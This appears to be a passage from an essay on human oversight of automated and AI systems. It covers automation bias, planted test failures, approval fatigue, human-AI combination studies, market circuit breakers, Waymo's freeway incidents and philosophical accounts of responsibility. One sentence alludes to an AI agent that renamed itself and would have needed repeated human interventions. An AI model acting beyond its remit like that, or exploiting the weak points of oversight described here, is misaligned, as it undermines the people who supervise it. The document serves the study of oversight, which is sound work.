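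Explanations have a mixed record. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research found that simple explanations can reduce uncritical reliance on AI when the task is hard and people have an incentive, such as money, to get it right. An explanation presumably helps when it lets the reader see the error, but one that is merely easy to read may make a wrong answer more convincing.

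Alarms can also fail when there are too many of them. In 2009 ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, although a stall warning was sounding. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, attribute the crash to both human error and a design that presented many alerts at once. The crew had to pick out the stall warning while flying by hand, which they were no longer used to doing.

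### Planted failures

Airports use Threat Image Projection to give baggage screeners something to find. It inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable intervals, then tells the screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends doing the same for other supervisors with simulated faults.

Planted failures address both attention and attitude. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon, and an airport adds a fictional weapon to one bag in 50. Weapons now appear to the screener about 200 times as often, which the rarity experiments suggest should help. The screener cannot tell which weapons are fictional until reporting them, so the extra alertness should extend to real ones. That alertness may also lead to more searches of harmless bags.

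The method also lets employers measure *m*, which they can seldom do from real failures because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of *m* is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. This estimate holds only for errors like the planted ones. A reviewer who catches every misspelt name may still miss a payment to the wrong account.

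Planting failures is easiest when a person reviews finished work. A software company can slip faulty code into a reviewer's queue and withdraw it before anyone uses it. A carmaker can't safely have a car act as if it hasn't detected a train, so drivers would have to practise in a simulator, where they expect something to go wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Some designers try to protect supervisors' judgement by asking for it before showing them the machine's answer. A doctor who has already heard a heart murmur has a reason to question an AI's verdict of "normal". The EDPS suggests this approach for tasks that are not urgent. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* offers some evidence for it, describing research in which physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

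Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea with an AI that got steadily worse. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

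The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and zero on the last ten. As a further clue that something had broken, the last ten came with pictures of different recordings.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block, where the AI alone would have scored 90%, to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, participants in the last block were right only when they contradicted the AI, so they rejected 58% of its errors and accepted the other 42%.

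Deciding first did not help. In the last block, participants who had decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so that gap on its own could be chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that deciding first didn't help than that it did harm.

The participants who decided first had the skill to do better. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Once the AI began to fail, those answers were also more accurate than the final ones, so participants were changing right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They also grew less confident in their initial answers, even though these had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The trials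 gave them no way to find out whether they or the AI had been right. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked about changes.

The physicians in the Columbia research deferred most when they saw a language model's explanation first. In the heart-sound trial, the AI gave only a one-word answer. Seeing the AI's output first may matter more when it includes an explanation.

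An AI in a clinic would probably not fall from 90% to zero within 40 patients, and a doctor there would know more about each patient than a recording reveals. The mismatched pictures may have confused participants as well as warned them. The result is still discouraging, because participants had no other task to attend to and had just reached their own decisions. Deciding first might still be worth the extra time to keep diagnostic skills in use, but the trial did not test this.

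### Fewer requests for approval

Approval requests give the supervisor of an AI agent as much time as they want for each decision. When users get too many requests, they stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, which found that 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. With that limit, the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner would have stopped at least nine times in 22 minutes.

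Developers can reduce the number of requests a user has to review by approving harmless ones automatically. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, two of them harmful, and its tired user catches half of the harmful ones. A filter then approves 90 of the requests. If both harmful requests are among the remaining ten, the user sees one harmful request in five instead of one in fifty, and has ten times as long to review each. The user might then catch 80% of the harmful requests instead of half.

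The filter may also approve some harmful requests by mistake. If it passes a share *k* of them to the user, the share caught is *k* × 80%. In this invented example, that is more than the original 50% as long as the filter wrongly approves less than 37.5% of the harmful requests. The fewer harmful requests the user caught originally, the more the filter can wrongly approve and still help.

Users can also let an agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This removes approval requests and suits work that is slow and easy to undo. But the agent no longer waits for the user, who may again have too little time to intervene. The user also has to monitor the agent instead of approving its actions, and monitoring is subject to lapses of attention.

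Mitchell and colleagues want developers to keep some interruptions and make them more demanding where careful thought matters most. They argue that people handle routine decisions with quick, automatic thinking and do not easily switch to careful thinking in the middle of a task. A request to delete a database that looks exactly like forty requests to open a file will probably get the same quick click.

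A high approval rate alone does not show that users are tired. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could produce that figure by never checking, or by checking carefully if the system was right 95% of the time. To tell which happened, an auditor would need to know how often officers disagreed with the system when it was wrong.

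### Patriot and AEGIS

Employers can influence all of this through the habits they teach. Kahn and colleagues compare two similar American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can label them as friendly, unknown or hostile. Both can fire either on a person's command or automatically unless a person stops them.

The Army preferred Patriot's automatic mode because it was faster. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default and noted that crews would have very little time to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics later said that the training relied on rote drills when it should have exercised crews' judgement. Crews also had a reason to trust Patriot, because it had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units mistook coalition aircraft for enemies in two incidents,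 and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the attack, and the person confirmed it.

The Navy gave people more of the work. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each contact, and they can do so by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might well be faulty. This approach addresses both attitude and skill, but it did not stop the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

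Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies can make automation bias more or less likely but cannot remove the risk of error. The comparison does not show which policy is safer, because it rests on a few accidents in different wars and does not count the aircraft that each service identified correctly. The Navy's manual also appeared three years after the shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from the disaster and is weak evidence of how the *Vincennes* crew had trained.

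More doubt about the machine might have saved the coalition aircraft, but more trust in it might have saved the airliner, so telling supervisors to be sceptical is not enough. They have to be able to tell when the machine is wrong, which is harder under stress.

### Training, colleagues and incentives

The EDPS wants training to include examples of the system failing, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Merely knowing about a system's limits may do less. Shortly before the first fatal Autopilot crash in the United States, in 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried the system and became so absorbed in e-mails and calls that the car passed several exits. He acknowledged in an e-mail that this was not a recommended use.

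Supervisors also need to know what the machine can do. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but communicated the change poorly to pilots. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. US investigators found that the pilots had not reacted to its unexpected activation as Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment.

Training prevents the loss of skill only if it continues. Research reviewed by de Winter and colleagues suggests that people forget step-by-step procedures more readily than continuous skills such as keeping a vehicle on course. In a 1958 experiment, people who returned to a simulated flying task one or two years after practising it did worse for the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of their training. Those 15 minutes matter little to someone going back to a job, but a supervisor who takes over in an emergency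 does not have that much time to warm up.

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors will get past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure could be close to 30%. The EDPS points out that reviewers who work at the same time without seeing each other's decisions are less likely to influence one another, but they may still have the same training and see the same misleading output.

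None of this helps if supervisors have a reason not to intervene. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received fair advice from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others received unfair advice from one that was not. The first group was no more likely to follow the advice than the second, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better displays or more rest would not change those priorities.

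Organisations can also notice failures that no individual could. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who check single outputs from those who monitor a system's performance over many cases. Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to do more monitoring, because a doctor sees one patient at a time. A hospital that regularly compared the AI's answers with patients' eventual diagnoses could detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, which most participants in the heart-sound trial missed. This check would come too late for the first patients, but it doesn't depend on anyone staying vigilant at the bedside.

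### Better detection or more activity

The table separates the remedies whose tests measured people's judgement or detection from those whose tests measured only what people did or said.

| Remedy | Difficulty it addresses | Result | Better detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Attention | Drivers respond sooner to warnings and learn when they can look away | Not shown |
| Shared steering | Attention, skill | Fewer owners say they would take their hands off the wheel | Not shown |
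| Explanations | Capacity | Some reduce uncritical reliance and others increase it | Mixed |
| Deciding first | Attitude | Less deference in one line of research, no gain in accuracy in a trial | Mixed |
| More frequent failures | Attention, attitude | Observers miss fewer targets when targets are common | Yes, in laboratory searches |
| Training with failures | Attitude | Less automation bias | Probably |
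| Feedback on results | Capacity | Programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how they had done | Probably, though practice may explain some of it |

The more promising remedies all expose people to failures, and the strongest results come from those that also show people whether they caught them. A driver whose car never fails gets neither the exposure nor the feedback, even if a camera tracks their eyes closely. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' view that supervisors do badly partly because of how others have arranged their work.

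The gains come from short experiments, however, and writers on the control problem could reply that people will get used to planted errors too. A company that planted failures every month could track *m* for the same reviewers over several years to see whether the improvement lasted. It would also have the kind of evidence that Green asks agencies to produce before they rely on a supervisor.

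## Do people add safety once the machine outperforms them?

Even a rested, attentive and well-trained supervisor can make results worse by wrongly overruling a better machine. The usual argument for keeping the supervisor is that two checks are safer than one.

### Two checks and what they miss

Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards and a machine misses 40%. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%, of hazards, so the pair does better than either alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this arithmetic to defend imperfect AI systems as a second check in laboratories. The gain is larger for a tired person who misses half of all hazards, because adding a machine that misses 30% cuts the total to 15%.

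But people and machines often find the same things difficult. The first pair could miss between 0% and 20% of the hazards, depending on how much their errors overlap. In the invented example below, 25 of 100 hazards are hard to see. Within each row, the errors are independent, and the person and the machine never communicate.

| Hazards | Person misses | Machine misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
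| 25 hard to see | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| 75 easy to see | 5 | 20 | 1.3 |
| All 100 | 20 | 40 | 13.3 |

The person still misses 20% and the machine 40%, but together they miss 13%, not 8%.

Deference makes the overlap larger. Alberdi et al. (2009) describe a tool that highlights targets on a radar screen. If it fails to highlight a target, even an experienced operator may miss one they would have seen without the tool. In the example of 100 hazards, the machine misses 40, of which a person looking independently would miss 8. If the person trusts the lack of an alert enough to miss 20 of the 40, the pair does no better than the person alone. A person who relied on the machine completely would miss all 40. Radpour recognises this danger but expects an AI adviser's errors to stay largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. That is optimistic, given that physicians in the heart-sound trial gave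 up correct answers they had already reached.

The formula also leaves out the cases the machine gets right. Suppose a machine decides 95 of 100 cases correctly. Its supervisor corrects 3 of the 5 errors but wrongly overrules 4 of the 95 correct decisions, so together they get 94 right. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *o* the share of its correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly overrules. The supervisor improves accuracy only if

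*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*.

A supervisor who corrects 60% of a machine's errors reduces the total number of errors only if they overrule less than about 3.2% of its correct decisions when it errs 5% of the time, or less than 0.6% when it errs 1% of the time. As the machine improves, the supervisor therefore has to intervene more carefully just to avoid doing harm. If the two kinds of mistake differ in severity, each has to be weighted by the harm it causes. For example, a driver who brakes needlessly ten times but once avoids a train has still prevented more harm than they caused.

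### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

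The human-AI combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 on average, but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone, while the combination beat both partners by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI.

One of the experiments gave people the same kind of help on different tasks, from an AI that was equally accurate on each. The last column shows how often the person, the AI or both would have been right if their errors had been independent.

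| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

People working with the AI captured most of the possible gain on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, supervisors are least able to choose between their own answer and the machine's on the tasks where the machine is furthest ahead.

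In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, as writers on the control problem recommend. Those combinations did better than either partner by 0.22, but with so few results this could be chance. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing between options.

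AI has improved a lot since 2023, so it probably now outperforms people on more of these tasks. Even so, the case against human supervision is weaker than the averages suggest. The results varied widely, and the comparison with the better partner assumes that an organisation knows in advance which one that is. Most of the experiments also measured outcomes such as overall accuracy, but a supervisor may be most valuable for stopping a few disasters. The evidence counts against having people second-guess every decision a better machine makes, but it is less relevant to whether they should be able to stop the machine in an emergency.

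### Highly reliable aids

People do not consistently follow even an aid that is nearly always right. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, gave 36 people a fraud-detection task and an aid that highlighted important sources of information. They told some participants that the aid was 100% reliable, told others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and told the rest nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically.

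A 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues examines why highly reliable aids often lead to disappointing results. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on that paper, uses the German word *verschlimmbessern* (to make something worse by trying to improve it). The article suggests that people do this because they underestimate the AI, trust human judgement more, and want to contribute to a decision for which they are responsible. A radiologist who approves every AI answer may feel that they are not doing their job, even if approving them all would produce the most accurate diagnoses.

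The In-Mind article nevertheless opposes removing the person, which it calls impractical and often ethically unacceptable. It argues that removal would limit performance to the AI's level, when the person and the AI might do better together. It proposes instead that systems state their confidence as low, medium or high, describe their own weak spots, and decide alone when they are confident and the person tends to struggle.

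The ethical objection does not depend on accuracy, but the argument about lost potential does. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI helped mainly where people were already better than the AI, and that showing the AI's confidence had no significant benefit. Removing people from the cases a system decides alone may well be the best part of the proposal, but the system must be able to tell which cases need a person.

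### Cases where the model is unsure

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether a model's own confidence can be used to decide which questions to send to people. They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. On the main test set of 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among the people asked was right 49.9% of the time. Sending questions to people when the model's confidence was low raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

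People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%. If their errors had been independent, people would have correctly answered half of the questions the model got wrong, or about 15% of all questions. The overlap between errors in the invented table therefore also occurs in practice.

The model's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. On the deception questions, which most resemble supervising an untrustworthy agent, its confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones. People could help with some of these questions because they noticed social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at detecting technical threats. But using these different strengths requires knowing which cases to send to people and which to the model.

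The model outperformed people even on the questions where it was least confident, answering 37.7% correctly compared with their 28.4%. When people could see the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. On questions the model had answered wrongly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which could have been chance.

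The participants were members of the public recruited online, and Xu and colleagues point out that experts might do much better on the specialist questions. A stronger model would leave fewer errors to catch, though, and the remaining ones might be harder for people too.

### Five seconds in May 2010

An automatic safeguard avoids the difficulty of deciding when to trust a person. Stock exchanges have relied on preset limits for decades.

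On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. According to a joint report US regulators published that September, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then rapidly sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

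At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, prices steadied, then began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose anything, but it was enough to interrupt a loop of programs reacting to one another. Researchers still dispute how much the fund's order contributed to the crash.

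The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and some traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had just been trading. The market-wide halt was set to trigger if the Dow Jones index fell 10%, but the index fell only about 9%.

The present rules set tighter limits. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Fifteen minutes gives traders time to read the news and check their programs, which they would not have if trading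 continued. Knight Capital's router needed a similar cut-off.

### Cars that stop themselves

Pausing a market is fairly safe, but a car cannot simply pause on a motorway. United Nations rules for cars that keep their lane without the driver watching require the car to ask the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. If the driver does not respond within 10 seconds, the car puts on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second per second. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres while waiting and another 113 while braking at that rate. The whole procedure takes 17.5 seconds and about 410 metres of clear road.

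An automatic stop protects a driver who has fainted or fallen asleep, provided that the car can still detect the road ahead. It does not help when the car fails to detect a lorry, because the car then never prompts the driver to take over. Stopping in a live lane also creates a hazard for the traffic behind.

Automatic emergency braking helps in some of the cases where a supervisor gets less warning, by braking when a collision is imminent. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, estimates that it prevents about half of rear-end crashes. Those make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. It is useful when a supervisor looks away, but it does not replace the supervisor.

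### Waymo without a driver

Waymo's taxis offer the best available evidence on what happens when nobody sits at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compared the taxis' crashes with those of ordinary drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
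|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The comparison counts every crash that meets these definitions, regardless of fault. At the human crash rate, the cars would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same mileage. By the threshold rule, cars with this record are safer than the drivers they replace, even without a human supervising them.

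Waymo made the comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the result. But it used crash reports that federal rules require, published the underlying data, and followed methods that had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It also raised the figure for human drivers to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, which favours its cars. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

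The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the figures do not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. They also do not compare it with the same car under a good human supervisor. Waymo has no separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable one. It could not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that outside analysts also note that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.

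Most importantly for what happened next, the comparison excludes freeways.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after several taxis drove into sections closed for construction, and began restoring it in late July, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Between those dates, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how the problem recurred. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

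California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

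The ban and the crash record are compatible, because a car that drives past road workers without touching anyone adds nothing to a count of injuries, even if it comes within a metre of them. The incidents also do not show that Waymos are worse than people on freeways, because people drive into work zones too. Comparing them would require the number of incursions per mile for both.

Three cars entering the same closure does point to a weakness that doesn't show up in averages. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may read it correctly, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the mistake, so one fault can endanger a whole fleet. A person in each car might have provided an independent check, since a line of cones is easy to see and often visible for several seconds. But the Autopilot crashes are a reason to doubt that the person would have been looking.

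### The work left to people

Waymo's cars still depend on people, but most of them don't have to react within seconds. Remote staff can give a car information when it requests help with an unusual situation. This works only when the software detects that it needs help, and a car that classifies a closed lane as open may never send a request.

Public officials set many of the limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April. They require companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A fire chief who knows a street is dangerous can therefore keep a fleet away from it without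 watching any of the cars. Two minutes is too long to stop a car already driving towards a hose, but the order can still protect most of a long operation.

Someone must also decide when a system may restart. Waymo has to show the California DMV that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways. The failed fix earlier in the year is a reason to ask for a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 varied closures in a row without entering any. The company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who could help collect that evidence safely.

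Investigation requires people who can recognise a pattern that no single event reveals. One taxi in a closed lane might be a freak occurrence, but a dozen suggest a software fault. Regulators also need the power to withdraw a system altogether. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver.

All this work suits people better than watching a machine that hardly ever fails. Officials can take days over a decision, consult others and ask for more data. But they usually act only after something has gone wrong. The DMV's ban came six months after Waymo first paused its freeway service, so in the meantime, anyone working on those roads had only the software or luck to protect them.

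### Who checks the safeguard?

A safeguard can work as designed and still do harm. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions, but here staying still would have been safer.

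Limits can also change the behaviour they are meant to control. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended it that day. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them. The rule had worked as designed, so testing whether it stopped trading at 7% would not have revealed the problem.

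Safeguards also break unnoticed, because they sit idle most of the time. Suppose an emergency valve in a chemical plant fails silently once in 20 years on average. If staff test it once a year, a fault will last six months on average before they find it, so the valve will be out of action about 2.5% of the time. Monthly testing cuts that to about 0.2%. People are better at running these tests than at waiting for a rare failure, because they know when each test is due and get a result every time.

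A second safeguard helps little if it fails along with the first. If a car's driving software and its emergency brake rely on the same camera, a cloud of dust can make both fail. A brake with its own radar would be less likely to fail in that dust, even if it were no more accurate overall.

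## Responsibility as shared agency between people and machines

After two crashes in 2016, the companies involved took different views of who was responsible. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted part of the responsibility. In May, the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot died when the car hit a lorry. The company expressed sympathy but described the customer as "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

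Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, uses these crashes to ask who is responsible when a machine does most of the work and people supervise it. Robert Sparrow and other philosophers had warned of responsibility gaps, harms for which no one seems to meet the ordinary conditions of blame. They argued that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine they can neither predict nor control, and that the machine cannot be held responsible either. Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone excuses nobody, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does. He argues that a gap could arise only if the machine acted independently, as another person might, and that today's cars and military robots do not.

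### Four grades of agency

Nyholm grades agents by what they can do within a limited domain such as road traffic. Each grade adds an ability to those of the previous grade.

1. Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. An example is a simple robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
2. Principled agency is pursuing a goal within rules, as footballers do when they try to score without handling the ball.
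3. Supervised and deferential agency is doing so under an authority who can stop the agent or take control, as a referee can stop play.
4. Responsible agency is also understanding criticism of one's actions and responding to it, either by defending them or by changing them.

A self-driving car has the first three. It uses its sensors to reach a destination and follows traffic rules on the way. It is also supervised, because a person inside can take over or engineers can change its software. But it cannot discuss whether it was right to overtake a cyclist. Similarly, a small child can follow its parents' rules but cannot yet argue about them.

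### Raking leaves and robbing a bank

In collaborative agency, several parties act together, and one may set the goal and supervise while another carries it out. Nyholm says that a parent who tells a child to rake leaves and checks that the child does the job properly is collaborating with the child, even though the child does most of the work. But a child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone, because the game was the child's own idea.

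A self-driving car never starts a trip on its own initiative. The passenger chooses the destination, such as a grocery store, while designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car should drive and which rules it should follow. Nyholm concludes that the car's agency is always collaborative. This makes the car less independent than the child, who can also choose to play.

To show who is responsible in such an unequal partnership, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult, whose idea it was, supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, because the adult started and managed the robbery and only the adult can answer for it. Nyholm likewise holds people responsible for what their cars and military robots do.

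The robbery example makes responsibility look easier to assign than it is. The adult is already doing wrong before the child fires, and would be responsible even if the shot came too quickly for anyone to stop it. Driving to a grocery store, by contrast, is not wrong. A car crash on the way is more like a child swinging the rake and hitting a passer-by before the parent can move. We might blame the parent if the child had done this before, or if the parent had wandered off, but probably not otherwise. To decide who is to blame, we therefore need to know what the supervisor could have foreseen and prevented, as well as who set the goal and supervised the work.

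### The supervising passenger and the monitoring maker

Nyholm compares two cases modelled on the crashes of 2016. In the first, a person in an automated car supervises the driving and would take over if necessary. Nyholm considers this person responsible, as Tesla did. In the second, the car's makers monitor its performance and regularly update it so that it drives as they think it should. Nyholm holds the makers mainly responsible in this case, and Google accepted part of the responsibility.

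Many cars fit both descriptions. The owner chooses the destination and watches the road, while the maker collects data and sends out new software. Nyholm says the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means. He proposes five questions for working out how they should divide the responsibility, but does not try to settle the division himself. The table applies the questions to two of the earlier situations, both involving a Level 2 car.

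| Nyholm's question | Lorry in plain view for 10 seconds | Only sign is a warning 1 second before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the car? | The driver | The driver, in name |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The driver | Nobody, in the time left |
| Whose preferences does its driving style follow? | Mostly the maker's | Mostly the maker's |
| Who is better placed to observe its behaviour on the road? | The driver on this trip, the maker across all its cars | The maker, if its data reveal that the cameras are failing |
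| Who understands how it works, at least in outline? | The maker, and to some extent the driver | The maker |

For a driverless taxi, the company is the answer to nearly every question about who controls the car. Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles also matter, because some responsibilities don't depend on direct control. A taxi company may owe its passengers a safe journey even when none of its staff is watching the car.

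### When nobody can stop the car in time

Nyholm's supervising passenger "would take over" if needed, but when the time margin is negative, the passenger would try to take over and fail. Nyholm's definition of supervised agency requires an authority who can stop the agent or take control. By that definition, the driver in the right-hand column is not supervising the car during the final second, even if the owner's manual says otherwise. If the driver is responsible for the crash, it must be for something else, such as using the software in thick fog.

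The maker cannot stop the car in that second either, but it supervises over weeks, through data and updates, and so has time to prevent the next failure. In the first crash of its kind, the maker may be responsible only for what it should have discovered in testing. By the tenth, it has had nine similar crashes to learn from and could have changed the software, limited the car's speed or switched the feature off. NHTSA's investigation of nine Full Self-Driving crashes in poor visibility concerns a pattern of this sort, and Waymo's repeated drives into closed freeway lanes are another example. Responsibility for failures that are too fast for a driver therefore shifts towards the maker, and the shift grows as evidence accumulates.

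Nyholm thinks there might be a genuine responsibility gap in one exceptional case, where people have lost control of a system altogether and can neither stop nor update it. He does not want fears about such systems to shape how we think about the cars we have, and he thinks we must build only machines that people can control, update or at least stop.

Nyholm counts indirect control as control, so a car whose maker can update it next month is under control even if nobody could have prevented today's crash. Knight Capital's trading software, which took its staff 45 minutes to stop, would also be under control. On this view, the speed of a failure affects which people are responsible, but someone must still answer for the harm. Having to answer for it does not imply fault, however, and a maker that tested its cars thoroughly and fixed each problem promptly might be able to justify its conduct.

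### Failures too rare to watch for

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether it is fair to blame a driver who had ten seconds to react but was not watching. They consider fully autonomous cars that are safer than the average human driver. German cars had about one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, so a safer car might have one every 2 million. Someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would take more than 130 years to cover that distance. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin find it implausible that an otherwise idle person could stay focused on such a rare danger.

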